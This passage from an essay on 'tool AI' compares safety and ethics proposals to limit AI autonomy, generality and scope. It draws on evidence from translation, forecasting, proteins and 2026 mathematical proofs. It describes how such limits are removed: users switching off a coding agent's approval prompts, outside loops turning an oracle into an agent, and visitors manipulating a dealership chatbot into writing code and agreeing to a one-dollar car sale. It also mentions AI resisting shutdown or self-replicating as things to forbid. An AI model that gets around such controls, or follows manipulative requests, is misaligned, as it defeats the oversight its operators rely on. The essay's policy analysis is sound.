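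Claude Code works like Karnofsky's tool AI until the user turns off the approval requests, and users who turn them off as they gain confidence are doing roughly what he recommended. In Anthropic's study, 73% of the actions that customers' agents took through its service seemed to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87% for simple actions but only 67% for complex ones, such as hunting for unknown security flaws. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see everything its customers do. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone relying on human approval, because bad decisions in complex work are the hardest to notice later. People also still direct much of Anthropic's own research and development. Anthropic rated Claude as the "lead" on 26% of that work, and none of the work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic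 R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example, was ever purely a tool. Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps whichever ones increase traffic and advertising revenue. Over time the service comes to behave as if it were pursuing those increases itself, and Gwern calls it a "secret agent". But the people at Google who choose among the versions have those aims. The example mostly shows that a program can be a tool for its users and also a means of influencing them.

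### Can engineers make an oracle that stays an oracle?

Aguirre concedes that a very general and capable oracle may be hard to keep passive. The reason he gives in Keep The Future Human is that pushing hard on any one of autonomy, generality or capability tends to increase the other two. For example, to explain how to repair a large program, a model has to work out which files to change, in what order, and how to test the result. A model that can do this can also make the repair itself if it is run in a loop with access to the files.

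Training the oracle to avoid questions about what to do looks easier to defeat than his other remedy, weakening its planning. A user who can't ask what to do next could instead ask a factual question, such as which command an experienced engineer would probably type next. An outside program could ask that question a thousand times in a row. If the oracle also learned to avoid such questions, it would be of little use to engineers. Anyone with a downloaded copy could also train the reluctance away.

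Weak planning is harder to work around. A loop can prompt a model for one step at a time and keep a record, but it can't easily supply the foresight to take a step whose benefit comes only much later. Restoring that ability would take more training, probably a lot more. But long-range planning is much of what customers now pay for, and a company that removed it would lose business to companies that didn't, so removing it probably requires a law that applies to all of them. A limit on computation wouldn't be enough, because companies could still train models to plan within the limit.

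### A fingerprint system finds new users

Limits on scope can fail without any change to the technology. In "function creep", people gradually start using a system built for one purpose for another. Eurodac, the European Union's asylum fingerprint database, is a well-documented case. It opened in January 2003 to compare asylum seekers' fingerprints. A match could show that someone had already applied in another member country, which might then be responsible for the claim.

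In 2013 EU lawmakers voted to let national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search the fingerprints that people had been required to give when claiming asylum. Police could do this when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. The EU's data protection supervisor had objected that nobody had shown the police needed this access. Lawmakers required police to search national databases first, among other conditions, and access began in July 2015.

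Eurodac still compared fingerprints and only reported its matches. Nobody had to train a new model or collect different data. Karnofsky's and Aguirre's tests would give the same results in 2016 as in 2003, and so would a test that required only a defined task. The users and the setting changed, and the ethics proposal also calls for builders to specify those. But specifying them in 2003 didn't stop a later legislature from changing them.

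The narrow technology did prevent some other changes. Police couldn't use a fingerprint matcher to write reports or listen to telephone calls. Aguirre observes that narrow AI needs retraining before it can do a new task, and retraining takes suitable data, engineers and money. In Te Hiku's case it would also take permission. These requirements give people time to object and discourage anyone with only a passing idea for a new use.

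The same cost gives companies a reason to prefer general models from the start. Gwern quotes Bostrom's argument that a modern economy has too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was ready. Software that can learn new tasks by itself has a great advantage. Companies sometimes prefer narrow models, but mainly because large models are expensive to run. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says companies were already "distilling" large models into smaller, more specialised ones by training the small models on the large ones' answers.

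### Products that only look narrow

Many products that seem to do one job run on a general-purpose model. A company can make a customer-service bot without training anything. It might instruct an existing model to discuss only the company's cars, give it the current price list, and add a filter that blocks rude replies. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got a bot based on ChatGPT to write computer code and to agree to sell a new car for one dollar. The bot could do both because the underlying model could, although the dealer needed neither ability.

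Developers can impose stronger restrictions. They could let the bot choose only from a list of approved answers, so that no request could make it write code. A bank could let its bot look up a balance but give it no means of moving money. These limits hold however the model behaves, and testers can check them. They also make the product less flexible, and flexibility was the main reason to use a general model.

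A medical transcriber built on Whisper is a better candidate for a well-scoped system because it has a defined task and known users, and a clinic can test it on its own recordings for the kind of invented sentences that Koenecke and colleagues found. But suppose the supplier replaces Whisper with a general model that accepts audio, then adds a summary of each visit in the spring, a suggested diagnosis in the summer, and a draft prescription in the autumn. Each new feature may take only a few lines of instructions. But a conversation has one correct transcript and many possible summaries, and a wrong diagnosis is much more dangerous than a misspelled name. The clinic would need new tests every season, even though the product's name and button had not changed.

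A supplier could promise not to do this, and a contract or regulator could hold the supplier to it. The product would then be well scoped in its use, but no later restriction can change how a company obtained its training data. Te Hiku turned down a version of Whisper that did exactly the job it wanted, because of the recordings OpenAI had used for training. Distilling the model into a smaller one wouldn't resolve that objection, because the smaller model would have learned from the larger one's outputs. It would probably lose many of the hidden abilities, though, and so come closer to Aguirre's idea of a narrow system.

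The hidden abilities matter only if somebody can reach them, so they hardly matter in a bot that picks from approved answers, but they matter a lot once a company connects the model to its email and payment systems. They also affect who can vouch for the product. The clinic knows how its doctors use the transcriber but not what is in the training data, while the model's maker knows the data but may not know the clinic exists. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic acknowledges that it has a limited view of what its customers build, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades some of their agents ordered were real. With Te Hiku's recogniser, the same small group knows both what is in the data and how the recogniser is used.

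Restricting a general model can therefore make it meet the conditions about task, users and testing, if the restriction is firm and somebody enforces it. The restricted model meets the conditions about data only if the general model already did. Someone who cares mainly about wrong prescriptions could reasonably accept the restricted product. Gebru probably wouldn't, because the clinic can't make the model meet the conditions about data.

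### Which limits are easiest to remove?

| Limit | Who can remove it | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent asks before each action | The user | A change of settings |
| A general model only answers | A developer who can send it requests | A short outside program, tools and payment for computation |
| A general model has weak long-range planning | Its maker, or someone with a copy | Substantial further training |
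| A general model has instructions to do one job | The company selling the product, and sometimes a customer | New instructions or a clever request |
| A narrow model can do only one task | A developer | New data, training and tests |
| A narrow system serves only certain users | Its owner or a legislature | A decision, and perhaps a vote |

The limit on a general-purpose model's autonomy is the easiest to remove, and many people can remove it and gain from doing so. Instructions that restrict such a model to one job are nearly as weak. A narrow model's limits are harder to remove because no one can switch on abilities it doesn't have. It is also easy to let a narrow model act by itself, but the worst it can do is usually less harmful, as with a route planner that drives a car and could crash it but couldn't empty the owner's bank account.

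The limit on who may use a system is unusual because removing it takes almost no technical work but does require authority. Millions of people can change a setting on a coding agent, perhaps without anyone else noticing, but only EU lawmakers could open Eurodac to the police, and they had to do it in public after years of argument. Asylum seekers still lost privacy, but their defenders had a chance to object.

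Narrow training is therefore the most durable of these limits, and it helps with both sides' worries. It keeps a system out of Aguirre's triple intersection even if somebody gives it complete autonomy, and it keeps the task from expanding one feature at a time. Aguirre's scheme still lets companies build general oracles, whose remaining safety limit is the easiest to remove. Gebru's would forbid general oracles, but the police could still use a narrow system built to her standard.

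## What would be lost by giving up general systems?

Narrow training lasts better than the other limits, but people will accept it only if they can do without what it rules out. Aguirre and Gebru both think they can. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefits if nobody builds superintelligence. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that using one giant model for everything "results in subpar tools for many people around the world", which, if true, means some people would be better off without it.

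Aguirre would give up the triple intersection, so people could still ask a chatbot to translate a letter or explain a contract. Gebru would give up all general-purpose models, including that chatbot. Researchers can test Gebru's claim by giving general and specialised systems the same task. Aguirre's is harder to test because nobody has built full AGI as he defines it. The nearest evidence is what today's most autonomous general systems have done that narrower or more closely supervised ones haven't.

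### Translators for Ethiopia and Ghana

In 2021 Lesan, the Ethiopian-language company that Gebru works with, compared its translator with those of much larger companies. *Lesan* (Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin, 2021) reports that experts chose 20 short news stories and scored each translation from 0 (completely wrong) to 4 (accurate and fluent), without knowing which system had produced it. Lesan came first in all six directions between English, Amharic and Tigrinya, though its own staff ran the test. It scored 2.78 against Microsoft's 2.01 from Tigrinya into English, and 2.33 against 2.32 from English into Tigrinya, which is effectively a tie.

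Two years later, Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023), in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, examined No Language Left Behind, Meta's model for two hundred languages. This time they scored translations of Twi, a Ghanaian language, and used a local translator called Khaya instead of Lesan. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. For each test, it shows the better of the Meta model's two settings for Twi.

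| Test | Khaya | Google Translate | Meta's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Twi, everyday speech | 15.2 | 15.6 | 8.12 |
| Twi to English, everyday speech | 29.7 | 28.0 | 6.90 |
| English to Twi, news | 8.47 | 8.62 | 7.02 |
| Twi to English, news | 8.30 | 18.4 | 10.3 |

Meta had advertised "high-quality results" in 55 African languages, and its scores on everyday speech don't fit that description. But Google's translator roughly tied with Khaya on three tests and got more than twice Khaya's score on the fourth. The test also used a small version of Meta's model, with 600 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a larger one might have done better.

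Hadgu and his colleagues found a more likely advantage for local organisations in the training data. About half the Amharic sentences in Meta's collection came with a web address. Nearly a fifth of those came from eight websites, none of which had any Amharic written by people. The sites had apparently translated their pages with a program such as Google Translate, so Meta's model was learning Amharic partly from machine translations that contained mistakes. Anyone at Lesan who read the pages would probably have noticed that a machine had translated them.

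These early results come from comparing translators for a few languages with translators for many. The results provide little evidence about general-purpose models, because Google Translate and Meta's model only translate.

### Chatbots as translators

More recent studies have tested the models behind chatbots, and the results vary widely between languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) tested how well models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google translate English sentences into two West African languages. Three speakers of each language gave 50 sentences scores out of 5. The models averaged between 4.0 and 4.5 in Hausa, which has 58 million speakers, but between 1.0 and 2.2 in Fongbe, which has 2.3 million. A gap that wide is unlikely to come from the choice of raters, but the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so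 current ones may do better.

One cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces, such as common words and word endings, before a model processes it. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) explains that a tokenizer shared among many languages often breaks Tigrinya words in unhelpful places. A multilingual model may also confuse Tigrinya with Amharic, which uses the same script. Specialists can design a tokenizer around Tigrinya's word parts, but a company serving a hundred languages has less reason to do so.

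A specialised translator might therefore do much better in Fongbe. Adjovi and her colleagues mention one from 2021, English2Gbe, which scored 44.8 BLEU on a set of Fongbe sentences, while the best general model in their own study scored about 7. But the two tests used different sentences, and some of the reference translations in the newer test were faulty, including one that was in Chinese. The difference in scores is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't establish a sixfold advantage.

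Ghana NLP, another of Gebru's examples, has run the broadest test of models in Ghanaian languages. In *Nsanku*, Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 general models Bible verses in 43 languages. The leading models were good in some languages and poor in others, and the researchers concluded that people can't yet rely on them for Ghanaian languages at scale. The test didn't include a specialised translator, so it doesn't show whether anything better exists for Nkonya, the language with the lowest scores. For many of these languages, there may be no alternative to general models.

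*AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Science writers summarised 230 scientific papers, and professional translators put the summaries into Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and isiZulu, inventing scientific terms where the language had none. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's translation model on some of this material and tested it on the rest. They scored the translations with COMET, a program that estimates how good a person would find them.

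A fairly small translation model can nearly match a leading general model on single sentences. Meta's translation model scored 67.3 after extra training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 after seeing ten examples. Without the extra training or the examples, Meta's model was slightly ahead, by 65.9 to 65.0. The general models did better on whole documents, where GPT-5.4 and one of Google's models both scored 48.3 and the best model that anyone can download scored 44.0.

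The successful specialist here is the same family of models that Gebru criticised. It is narrow in its task but covers a great many languages, and Abdulmumin and his colleagues credit its success largely to that breadth. This complicates Gebru's criticism, because training on one language can improve translation of related ones. A model trained on two hundred languages may have picked up patterns useful for translating Luganda that a company with only Luganda data would lack.

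General models can also become better specialists with extra training. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) describes general models trained further on text in 20 African languages. The best, with 14 billion parameters, translated better than Meta's largest translation model, which has 54 billion. It began as Qwen 3, which had very little African-language ability, and it beat models that had started with more. General competence seems to have mattered more than previous exposure to the languages. But the method doesn't always work. When Abdulmumin and his colleagues tried a smaller model from the same project, it often wrote fluent text that failed to translate the sentence.

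Gebru is right that general models give many people poor tools. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it examined did better in English than on average across 14 African languages. But where a general tool is poor, a better specialized one may not be available. If general models disappeared tomorrow, a Fongbe speaker in Benin would lose little, but a Hausa speaker in Nigeria would lose a decent translator that can also answer questions about a school assignment or a tax form.

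Her argument is stronger as a complaint about investment, because no test can include the translator that a small company would have built if its investors hadn't told it to close. So the evidence supports keeping money and data under local control more clearly than it supports abandoning general models.

### Hurricanes and proteins

Weather forecasting is one of the best examples of how much a narrow system can do. A Google DeepMind model predicts the path and strength of hurricanes. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That gives a coastal town an extra day to decide whether to evacuate.

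Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center during the first part of the 2026 season. By 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and had predicted their strength about as well. The official forecasters, who still issue the warnings, are hard to outperform because they are human experts who can consult several models, including this one.

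Forecasters could keep this model under either sacrifice, because it has a defined task and its forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days. The comparison doesn't show that it would beat a general-purpose model, but a general-purpose model would have to be extraordinarily good for forecasters to miss having one.

Biology used to look just as clear. Besides AlphaFold, biologists had specialised models that design new proteins. Then in November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of attachment for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs attached, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

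Specialised models helped OpenAI supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the experiment doesn't show that a general model can replace specialised ones. The 11% success rate is also hard to interpret unless we know how often specialised models alone would succeed on the same targets. The general model probably adds flexibility. A biologist can describe an unusual requirement in ordinary language and the model can write a program for it, whereas a specialised design model accepts only the kinds of request its makers planned for.

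Gebru's rule would let the biologist keep the specialised models but not the model that connects them. Aguirre's rule would probably allow both, since people decide which proteins to make and test.

### The proofs of 2026

The greatest loss from giving up general-purpose models in 2026 would have been in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of dots on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the result came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise describes a language model trained for general reasoning.

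Two much more famous results followed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. Whether they could had been an open question for about 90 years. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's general-purpose model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) also mentions 706 significant results that OpenAI released together in October.

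No system built only for mathematics appears to have matched these results, but that doesn't prove that one couldn't. Mathematics suits a narrow system rather well because a proof is either valid or not. Companies have also put far more money into general models.

Narrow software was also essential to the proofs. Alpöge released his as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No person could have read it all, but independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several checking programs. The general model searched for the proof, but people can trust the result because much simpler programs checked it. Those programs need no general knowledge or ability to find proofs.

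It is less clear how much people outside mathematics would have lost without the proofs. In *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac (2026) reports that practical uses of the Navier–Stokes result may be years away, if they come at all. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, even mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026) that they weren't learning much from the solution. They value a hard problem partly for the ideas people develop while solving it. People might also have proved the results anyway. Williams reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

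How much the systems did by themselves matters to Aguirre's claim. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. If they all ran the whole time, they did as much work as one agent would do in a century. Nobody could have approved each step. Such a system is close to the triple intersection and may be in it.

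The Riemann proof looks more like a person using a tool. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search from an easier version of the problem towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. If his account is right, the most celebrated of these results didn't require a system that worked without people. It still required a very capable general model, which Aguirre would allow only below his limit on computation.

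### Why a car needs to know about parades

A narrow task can still require broad knowledge, as Aguirre says of driving. A fairly small AI system can drive well most of the time. Making it reliable enough for a job where mistakes can kill people is hard, because the remaining mistakes come from a great many unusual situations.

Suppose there are a thousand kinds of strange event on the road, such as a parade, a loose horse or a fire hose across a lane, and each happens once in ten million miles. A car would meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. But Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, enough to meet each kind only about 27 times. A system that had to learn every kind separately would have very few examples of each, while one that knew what parades and hoses were could often work out what to do the first time. Waymo has had trouble with closed lanes and police hand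 signals, which suggests that such cases are hard even for the most experienced company.

Translation has the same difficulty. Amharic, unlike English, uses different words for "you" when addressing a man and a woman. To translate "you're late" into Amharic, the translator may have to work out who is speaking to whom from something three paragraphs earlier. This may partly explain why general models did better than the others on whole documents.

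Predicting hurricanes or protein shapes depends much less on this kind of common knowledge. The inputs always have the same form, and the measurements contain everything the system needs. This makes these tasks good candidates for narrow systems but a misleading guide to tasks that involve people.

A system can know about many things and still do only one, as a car that understands parades still only drives. Aguirre can therefore accept broad knowledge inside a narrow product fairly easily. Gebru would find it harder to accept, because broad knowledge usually comes from huge collections of text and images that nobody can fully document. Her conditions on data might reduce reliability more than her condition on the task.

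### What each kind costs

Narrow systems can take far less computation to train. By Aguirre's figures, the computation used to train GPT-4 could have trained AlphaFold 100,000 times. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-4, and Aguirre's ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even if it is ten times too high, the same computation could have trained AlphaFold 10,000 times.

But the expense includes training data as well as computation. Scientists had spent decades measuring the protein shapes that AlphaFold learned from, and most tasks have no such archive. The maker of a general-purpose model pays an enormous amount once and spreads it over millions of uses, including some too small for anyone to build a special tool, such as turning a village school's fire instructions into a comic strip.

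Narrow systems also need less computing power to run. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes translation models for African languages, made smaller by removing the less useful parts and storing the remaining numbers less precisely. Together, the models cover 30 translation directions. A clinic with an old computer and an unreliable internet connection might prefer such a model to a better one that runs only in a distant data centre.

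DAIR's estimate for its own computing cluster compares owning computers with renting them. At $400,000, against almost $2 million a year in rent, the cluster would pay for itself in about ten weeks. But electricity, repairs and staff would presumably add to the price, and the saving depends on keeping the machines busy. A company training a general model could save money this way too. The estimate shows that a small organisation might be able to afford its own equipment, which matters a lot to Gebru's federation, but not that specialised models are cheaper.

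### What would Aguirre's world go without?

Aguirre expects that we would lose little by giving up general systems. He thinks people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and quotes the economist Michael Webb, who guessed that models the size of GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth. He also thinks scientists need better tools more than they need replacements. "To do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", he writes, because there are plenty of human ones.

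The record since then mostly supports his view of which kinds of benefit people can have. Forecasters got their extra day of warning from a narrow model. Biologists got new proteins by using a general model with specialised ones, and Alpöge got his proof by working with Claude. The record supports him less on speed. OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes in less than four days, and a rule requiring people to supervise every important step would have greatly slowed them. Such delays matter less in mathematics than in medicine, where patients may not be able to wait.

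Aguirre acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He answers that humanity can always build AGI later, once someone has made it safe, and that "almost everyone" would still enjoy the benefits, the exceptions being people who die in the meantime.

He doesn't put numbers on this, but the disagreement depends on how many deaths AGI would prevent and how much waiting would lower the chance of it killing everyone. As a rough example, if a disease kills 500,000 people a year and AGI would produce a cure five years sooner, waiting would mean 2.5 million more deaths, or about 0.03% of the world's population. On a simple count of people now alive, waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AGI killing everyone by more than 0.03 percentage points. If AGI could somehow prevent every death during those five years, about 300 million,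 the threshold would rise to nearly 4 percentage points.

Many people who worry about AGI put the risk well above 4%, though waiting might remove only part of it. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible would see waiting only as a delay.

AGI might also take away wages that people now earn. Aguirre cites a model by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators in which wages rise as machines take over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once machines can do nearly all of them. A nurse with a good AI assistant can treat more patients and earn more, until AI can do nearly all of the job and the hospital no longer needs the nurse. If the model is right, people who live on their wages could be better off without AGI, even if it were perfectly safe, unless governments found another way to share what it produced.

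## Has either side adopted the other's limits?

A system can meet both sets of conditions, as Te Hiku's recogniser does. A safety researcher could therefore require fairly obtained data before calling something a tool, and an ethics researcher could require that a well-scoped system never act alone. Some people on each side have partly adopted the other's limits.

### Five levels of autonomy

Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the model cards paper with Gebru and others, now works at Hugging Face. In February 2025, a month before Aguirre published his definition of tool AI, she and three colleagues there argued for a limit on autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper sorts systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. The table applies these levels to a shop's customer-service software.

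| Level | What the model controls | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Only its own output | It summarises a complaint for an employee |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | It looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | It checks the order, offers a replacement and books a courier |
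| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | It writes a program to find every customer with the same fault, and runs it |

At the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist. For example, they can prevent some leaks by giving the software no way to contact outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can write a function that nobody provided, so its developers can't list in advance everything it might do. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose building such agents.

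They reached this conclusion by collecting claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorting them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They considered how more autonomy would affect each value. Language models produce false statements at every level of autonomy, but an employee can correct a bad summary, whereas a multi-step agent may base ten further actions on it. For other values, benefits and risks grow together. An agent that does more of people's work is more helpful, and also more likely to replace them.

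This argument rests on reasoning and includes no measurements of how often systems at each level cause harm. Mitchell and her colleagues write that they found "no clear benefit" of full autonomy, although their appendix lists some, including complete automation of complex processes. They presumably mean that no benefit is worth the risk. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This example is a good reason to keep people in charge of irreversible decisions, but it doesn't show that every step towards autonomy makes every system more dangerous. Waymo's record on city streets suggests that removing the driver can prevent injuries.

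Mitchell's limit partly overlaps with Aguirre's. She and her colleagues treat the range of subjects and tasks an agent handles as a separate feature, "versatility", which doesn't affect its level of autonomy. A chatbot that only answers would be a simple processor, however many subjects it covered. A program that wrote and ran new code to control a greenhouse would be fully autonomous, even if it handled only tomatoes. Aguirre would worry much less about the greenhouse program because it is narrow.

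The four also say that if anyone does develop AGI, people should always keep some control over it. A machine that met this condition could resemble Karnofsky's tool-AGI, which was general and highly capable but left decisions to its users. Gebru would reject that machine because it has no defined task. Mitchell has argued for a limit that safety researchers also want, but her paper doesn't combine it with Gebru's requirement.

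Her limit is difficult to apply to coding agents. The paper's table describes the top level only as creating and running new code, which coding agents now do routinely. Elsewhere she and her colleagues specify code "beyond predefined constraints", which might not cover an agent confined to one folder with no internet connection. A regulator who adopted the limit would have to choose between banning a whole class of popular products and checking how well each company confines its agents.

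### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues had taken this question to the ethics community two years earlier in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), presented at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The paper is closer to a joint proposal than to a concession by ethicists, because its 22 authors did not all come from that community. One worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and two acknowledged money from funders associated with effective altruism, one of the movements in Gebru and Torres's acronym.

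Chan and his colleagues avoid dividing systems into agents and non-agents. They describe four characteristics that give a system more agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if its makers had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
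- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or looks a long way ahead.

They give the example of reviewing the research on a subject. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the subject, so its user no longer has to choose which papers matter and may lose the ability to do so.

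Autonomy corresponds mostly to directness of impact. A factory robot can work for weeks without an operator, but it follows a fixed routine and affects only the product in front of it. Chan and his colleagues call such a robot autonomous but say it lacks agency, so they would worry less about it than about a program that worked out its own way to raise a company's profits, even if a manager approved some of the program's steps.

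Chan and his colleagues expect people to lose power in two ways, which match the main fears of the safety and ethics camps. Societies might hand decisions to AI systems until nobody can take them back, as Aguirre warns, or the companies that run the systems might gain power over everyone else, as Gebru warns. Harm can also build up from decisions that look harmless one at a time. The paper cites evidence that a single rent-setting program may have helped push up rents across the United States.

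Chan and his colleagues also draw remedies from both safety and ethics proposals. Governments could limit computation, although tracking who uses it would threaten privacy. Developers could use datasheets and model cards to reveal possible harms before release. Society could also agree on a threshold of agency and keep any system above it out of fields such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice. This would restrict where people use such systems, whereas Mitchell wants nobody to build the most autonomous ones. Chan and his colleagues don't say where the threshold should be, and they think researchers still need better ways to measure agency.

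They make one suggestion that connects the two sets of limits. They argue that democratic control over data could slow the development of more agentic systems, because the most advanced systems need so much data. Ethicists usually defend such control for the sake of the people in the data, but it would also help restrain the systems that safety researchers fear. It would work less well if companies could train agents mainly on tasks that a computer can check, which takes far less data from the public.

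### Royalties and loyal assistants

Aguirre has borrowed in the other direction. In Keep The Future Human, he discusses "data dignity", a scheme in which people whose data trained an AI system would automatically receive royalties on the value it creates. He first mentions it as something that may help people whose work AI has made less valuable, and later recommends it as a way to spread AI companies' profits more widely. He concedes in a footnote that it conflicts with large technology companies' business models and would require legal action and new norms.

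Neither passage makes payment a condition for being a tool. Royalties are part of Aguirre's answer to the separate question of how to prevent the concentration of power once the Gates are closed.

Royalties would also fall short of what Gebru wants. If a company earned $10 billion from a model and gave a tenth of it to the 500 million people whose writing it had used, each would get $2 on average. Gebru wants companies to ask people first, and Aguirre doesn't say whether they could refuse. The right to refuse matters more than the price to Te Hiku, which turned down a company that offered to license its data.

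Aguirre's other borrowed idea is that AI assistants should have a duty of loyalty to their users. He expects assistants to become less loyal if nobody intervenes. He wants everyone to have access to loyal ones through public bodies, nonprofits or certified companies, and their makers to limit them according to "use case and risk level". This is about as close as he comes to asking for a well-scoped system. But the requirement applies only to assistants, he doesn't say what the limits would be, and a disloyal assistant could still be tool AI.

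Loyalty to users also doesn't protect other people the system affects. An AI assistant loyal to a landlord would recommend the highest rent tenants could pay, which is roughly the harm that Chan and his colleagues describe. Gebru's approach would also cover the tenants' interests.

### What signers of the superintelligence statement agreed to

So far these are proposals by individual researchers. Aguirre's institute has also organised two public appeals that contrast "tools" with the AI it opposes, and people with very different views have signed them.

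The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". The statement's website lists 71,390 signatures.

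The ban is all they agreed to. The word "tools" appears only in a note above the statement. The note says that "innovative AI tools" may bring health and prosperity, and that many companies want to build superintelligence "alongside tools". It doesn't define the word, so a tool might be any AI short of superintelligence.

The statement restricts the combination of generality and capability. Autonomy isn't part of the definition, so a system that only answered questions would still be illegal if it far outperformed everyone on every subject. This limit is closer to the one Aguirre proposed in 2023 than to his later triple intersection. The statement places no conditions on data or on the purpose of systems below the limit.

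The institute's announcement goes further. Hardin (2026) writes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that leading figures want "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" in areas such as health and education. Gebru could have written almost the same phrase, but it does not appear in the signed statement.

Hardin also defines superintelligence more broadly, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Under the note on the website, AI must significantly outperform people at "essentially all" of them. A model that beat everyone at 70% of cognitive tasks would count as superintelligence under the announcement's definition but not the website's.

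Several signers told the institute what kind of AI they wanted. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, supports "powerful AI tools" and opposes "autonomous smarter-than-human machines", which is close to Aguirre's position. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wants "specific AI tools" and objects to companies that groom children and make fortunes from advertising. He is complaining about existing products, most of which Aguirre would class as tools.

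Signers disagree about whether the ban should be permanent. Yoshua Bengio, who is designing Scientist AI, describes what researchers must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry says there is no need to pursue it. Both could sign because the statement sets conditions for ending the ban but includes no prediction that anyone will meet them.

### Thirty-three principles and one mention of tools

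The second appeal covers much more. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that its supporters wrote it in several workshops and finished it after a meeting in New Orleans. They published it on 4 March 2026. In Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, called it "a very clear alternative" to replacing people.

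The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes the alternative as "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". The declaration uses the word "tools" only there and does not define it. In the Future of Life Institute's PDF edition (2026), only the institute's name appears under the preamble. The other signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles that follow.

Those 33 principles do contain real limits, and the table sorts the most relevant ones by what they restrict.

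| Property | What the principles require | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | People can override AI and promptly shut down powerful systems. No AI may replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Independent reviewers examine highly autonomous systems before development if it isn't obvious that people can control them. | People may choose to delegate decisions |
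| Generality | Nobody develops superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. | General-purpose models below that level |
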